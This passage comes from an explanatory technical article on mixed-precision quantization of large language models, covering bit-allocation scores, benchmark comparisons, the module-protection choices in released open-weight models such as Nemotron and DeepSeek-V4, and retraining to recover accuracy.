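until no further upgrade fits. The score is the damage avoided per additional bit of storage, divided by a penalty for matrices that already have more than 3 bits. The researchers set γ to 10, because errors from the lowest widths spread through the rest of the model and later layers can't undo them.

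This example uses invented damage scores for two LLaMA-7B matrices. Going from 3 to 4 bits lowers the damage from 0.200 to 0.060 for a value matrix with 16.8 million weights, and from 0.120 to 0.030 for a down-projection matrix with 45.1 million. The reductions per billion bits of added storage are 8.3 and 2.0, so the value matrix gets the first upgrade. Upgrading it again to 5 bits would lower its damage from 0.060 to 0.018, which scores 2.5 without the penalty and 0.23 with it. With the penalty, the down-projection's 2.0 is the higher score, so both matrices reach 4 bits before either gets a fifth.

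The team compared this method with six others on Llama 2 7B, which has the same dimensions as LLaMA-7B. These are the accuracies with AWQ as the rounding method and 8-bit activations:

| Memory | Average bits | PIQA, MixQuant | PIQA, other methods | Winogrande, MixQuant | Winogrande, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 GB | 3.7 | 77.3 | 75.6–76.2 | 69.1 | 66.0–67.4 |
| 3.5 GB | 4.3 | 77.7 | 76.3–77.3 | 69.1 | 66.5–69.4 |
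| 4.0 GB | 4.9 | 77.8 | 77.0–77.5 | 69.1 | 68.4–69.0 |

At 4.0 GB, close to the memory needed to protect all down-projections, the choice of method hardly affects PIQA or Winogrande. Even at 3.0 GB the method leads by only one or two points, and without paired tests it is hard to tell how much of that is chance. The advantage is clearer on MMLU, where the method gained several points in most subject groups at the tightest memory limit.

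A control experiment on Llama 3.2 3B raises doubts about the older sensitivity scores. Misra and colleagues ignored sensitivity and assigned bits to fill the available 1.25 GB as fully as possible. With AWQ, average accuracy was 49.0%, higher than any of the six competing methods (40.4% to 48.5%) but well below the full method's 55.2%. With GPTQ, the plan without scores fell in the middle of the competitors. This plan may have benefited from other parts of the new method, such as its calibration, but the older scores are of little use if they cannot clearly improve on a plan that ignores sensitivity.

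In *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role*, HosseinpourFardi, Alihadi and colleagues (2026) replaced the scores with a fixed rule. It gives the gate and up-projection a bit width one step higher than attention's, and the down-projection one step lower. They took this pattern from tests on GPT-2. In Mistral 7B, at an average of 4.5 bits and with no matrix below 3, the rule gave a perplexity of 6.93, compared with 7.16 for a score based on how sharply errors in attention's output grow. But storing everything in 4 bits gave 6.94, so the rule's extra half bit per weight, about 0.44 GB, lowered perplexity by only 0.01. One reason may be that the available widths jumped from 4 bits to 8.

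The rule's results also show the danger of quantizing down-projections to very few bits. At an average of 3.5 bits, the rule without the 3-bit minimum assigned 2 bits to 30 of the 32 down-projections, and perplexity rose to 32.3. With the minimum, perplexity was 7.9.

Some methods divide the bits more finely. *SliM-LLM* (Huang, Qin et al., 2024) assigns bit widths to groups of 128 channels within a matrix. To average 2 bits, it gives the most important groups 3 bits and an equal number of the least important groups 1 bit. This lowered LLaMA-13B's perplexity to 8.9, from 20.4 with ordinary 2-bit GPTQ.

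### What developers protect in released models

Many recent open-weight models, such as Mixtral, are mixtures of experts. Each block has several alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Developers generally compress the experts most and keep the attention modules at higher precision.

According to the *gpt-oss* model card, the experts in OpenAI's 2025 open-weight models hold more than 90% of the weights and use MXFP4, a 4-bit format, so the larger model fits on one 80 GB chip. A Hugging Face configuration for this type of model excludes attention, the routers, the token embeddings and the output matrix from the conversion. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, also used 4-bit weights only for the mixture-of-experts parts of K2 Thinking, which roughly doubled its speed.

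*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also describes 4-bit experts and again cites their large memory use as the reason. But the model also uses 4 bits for part of its attention, the query-key calculation that selects which earlier entries to read. This speeds up long prompts, so developers do not always exempt attention from quantization.

These reasons are mostly about size and do not show that experts are less sensitive per weight. If experts hold 90% of a model's weights and use 4.25 bits, leaving everything else at 16 bits gives an average of 5.4 bits per weight. In LLaMA-7B, leaving attention at 16 bits and the rest at 4 would give an average of 8.0. Protecting modules this way can therefore add much more to the size of an ordinary model than to that of a mixture-of-experts model.

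In tests on mixture-of-experts models that process images and text, *MODE* (2026) found that quantizing the experts to 2 bits lowered accuracy noticeably, while quantizing attention to 2 bits made the models collapse. It attributes this difference to the fact that every token passes through attention but only some pass through a given expert. *Mira* (2026) adds that routers are small and that keeping them at high precision preserves the choice of experts.

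Nvidia published the most detailed account of which modules it protects. Its Nemotron models combine attention with Mamba layers, which carry information through the text in a memory of fixed size. In the Super model, the experts use 4 bits, while the attention matrices, most Mamba matrices and the output matrix use 8. The token table stays at 16 bits, and the average is 4.82 bits. In the smaller Lightning model, attention stays at 16 bits and the output matrix has 4-bit weights.

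*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* also shows how a sensitivity score can mislead. An automatic search attributed nearly half of Super's total sensitivity at 4 bits to the output matrix and rated the experts as robust. When Nvidia tested the parts directly, a 4-bit output matrix did not change accuracy, although it made the model's stopping point less stable. The experts affected accuracy most, and 4-bit experts caused much of the endless reasoning in the earlier version. Nvidia kept the output matrix at 8 bits to control the length of answers, and released a handwritten plan instead of one from the search.

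Lightning gained more than Super from more precise attention matrices. On MRCR, using 16 bits instead of 8 for these matrices recovered 3.0 points in Lightning, a clear improvement. In Super, doing the same for the query, key and value matrices recovered 0.8 points, which could be chance.

### Recovering accuracy by brief retraining

OpenAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek trained their models with quantization in place so that the weights could adapt to it. In DeepSeek's version, the optimizer keeps a precise copy of each expert weight, and the model calculates with a rounded one. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training applies the rounded weight's gradient directly to the precise copy. Moonshot says it trained Kimi this way because reasoning models write very long answers, and ordinary quantization often lowers their performance substantially.

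Nvidia measured how much of the accuracy lost to quantization a short round of retraining restores. The quantized model was trained to reproduce the original model's probabilities for the next token, and only the weights of the quantized matrices changed. In an early version of Super with an average of 4.8 bits, the median benchmark score was 97.7% of the original before retraining and 99.2% after 200 steps, so retraining recovered about two thirds of the loss. Training for 600 steps brought no further gain. The 200 steps took about four hours on 512 chips.

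For the final version, Nvidia compared three plans for assigning bits. The table gives the median score on 13 measures as a percentage of the original:

| Average bits | Before retraining | After 200 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.80 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| 4.82 | 99.0 | 100.1 | 99.7 |
| 4.90 | 99.8 | 98.6 | 99.7 |

Retraining moved the 4.82-bit plan from last place to first, and Nvidia released it. This is weak evidence that the ranking really changed, because the 4.90-bit plan's score moved by more than a point between 200 and 300 steps, as much as most of the differences between plans. By 300 steps, all three plans were within 0.2 points of one another.

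These plans all protect similar modules, so they cannot show whether retraining would reverse a large gap between attention and feed-forward modules. In the document-search experiment by Lei and colleagues, training after the removal closed most of such a gap but did not reverse it. Researchers can test this on a new model by retraining both single-module versions for the same number of steps on the same text, then repeating the paired test.

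Other training can also change sensitivity. Before quantizing the final version of Super, Nvidia trained it to imitate several specialized models. Endless reasoning then occurred in 1 of 776 bank-support runs at full precision and 3 of 776 with 4-bit experts. The experts no longer needed the protection they had seemed to need in tests on the earlier version, so a sensitivity test should use the exact version that will be released.

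Retraining can also harm a model if it reduces the error in each block's output rather than the error of the whole model. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues adjusted the weights of a quantized Mistral 7B to bring each block's attention output closer to the original. In the first block, where most matrices had 2-bit weights, the error fell by a factor of 4.6, but the whole model's perplexity rose from 7.4 to 239.5. The adjustment had passed a check on text held back from training, but that check measured the same block-level error, so only a test of the complete model revealed the damage.
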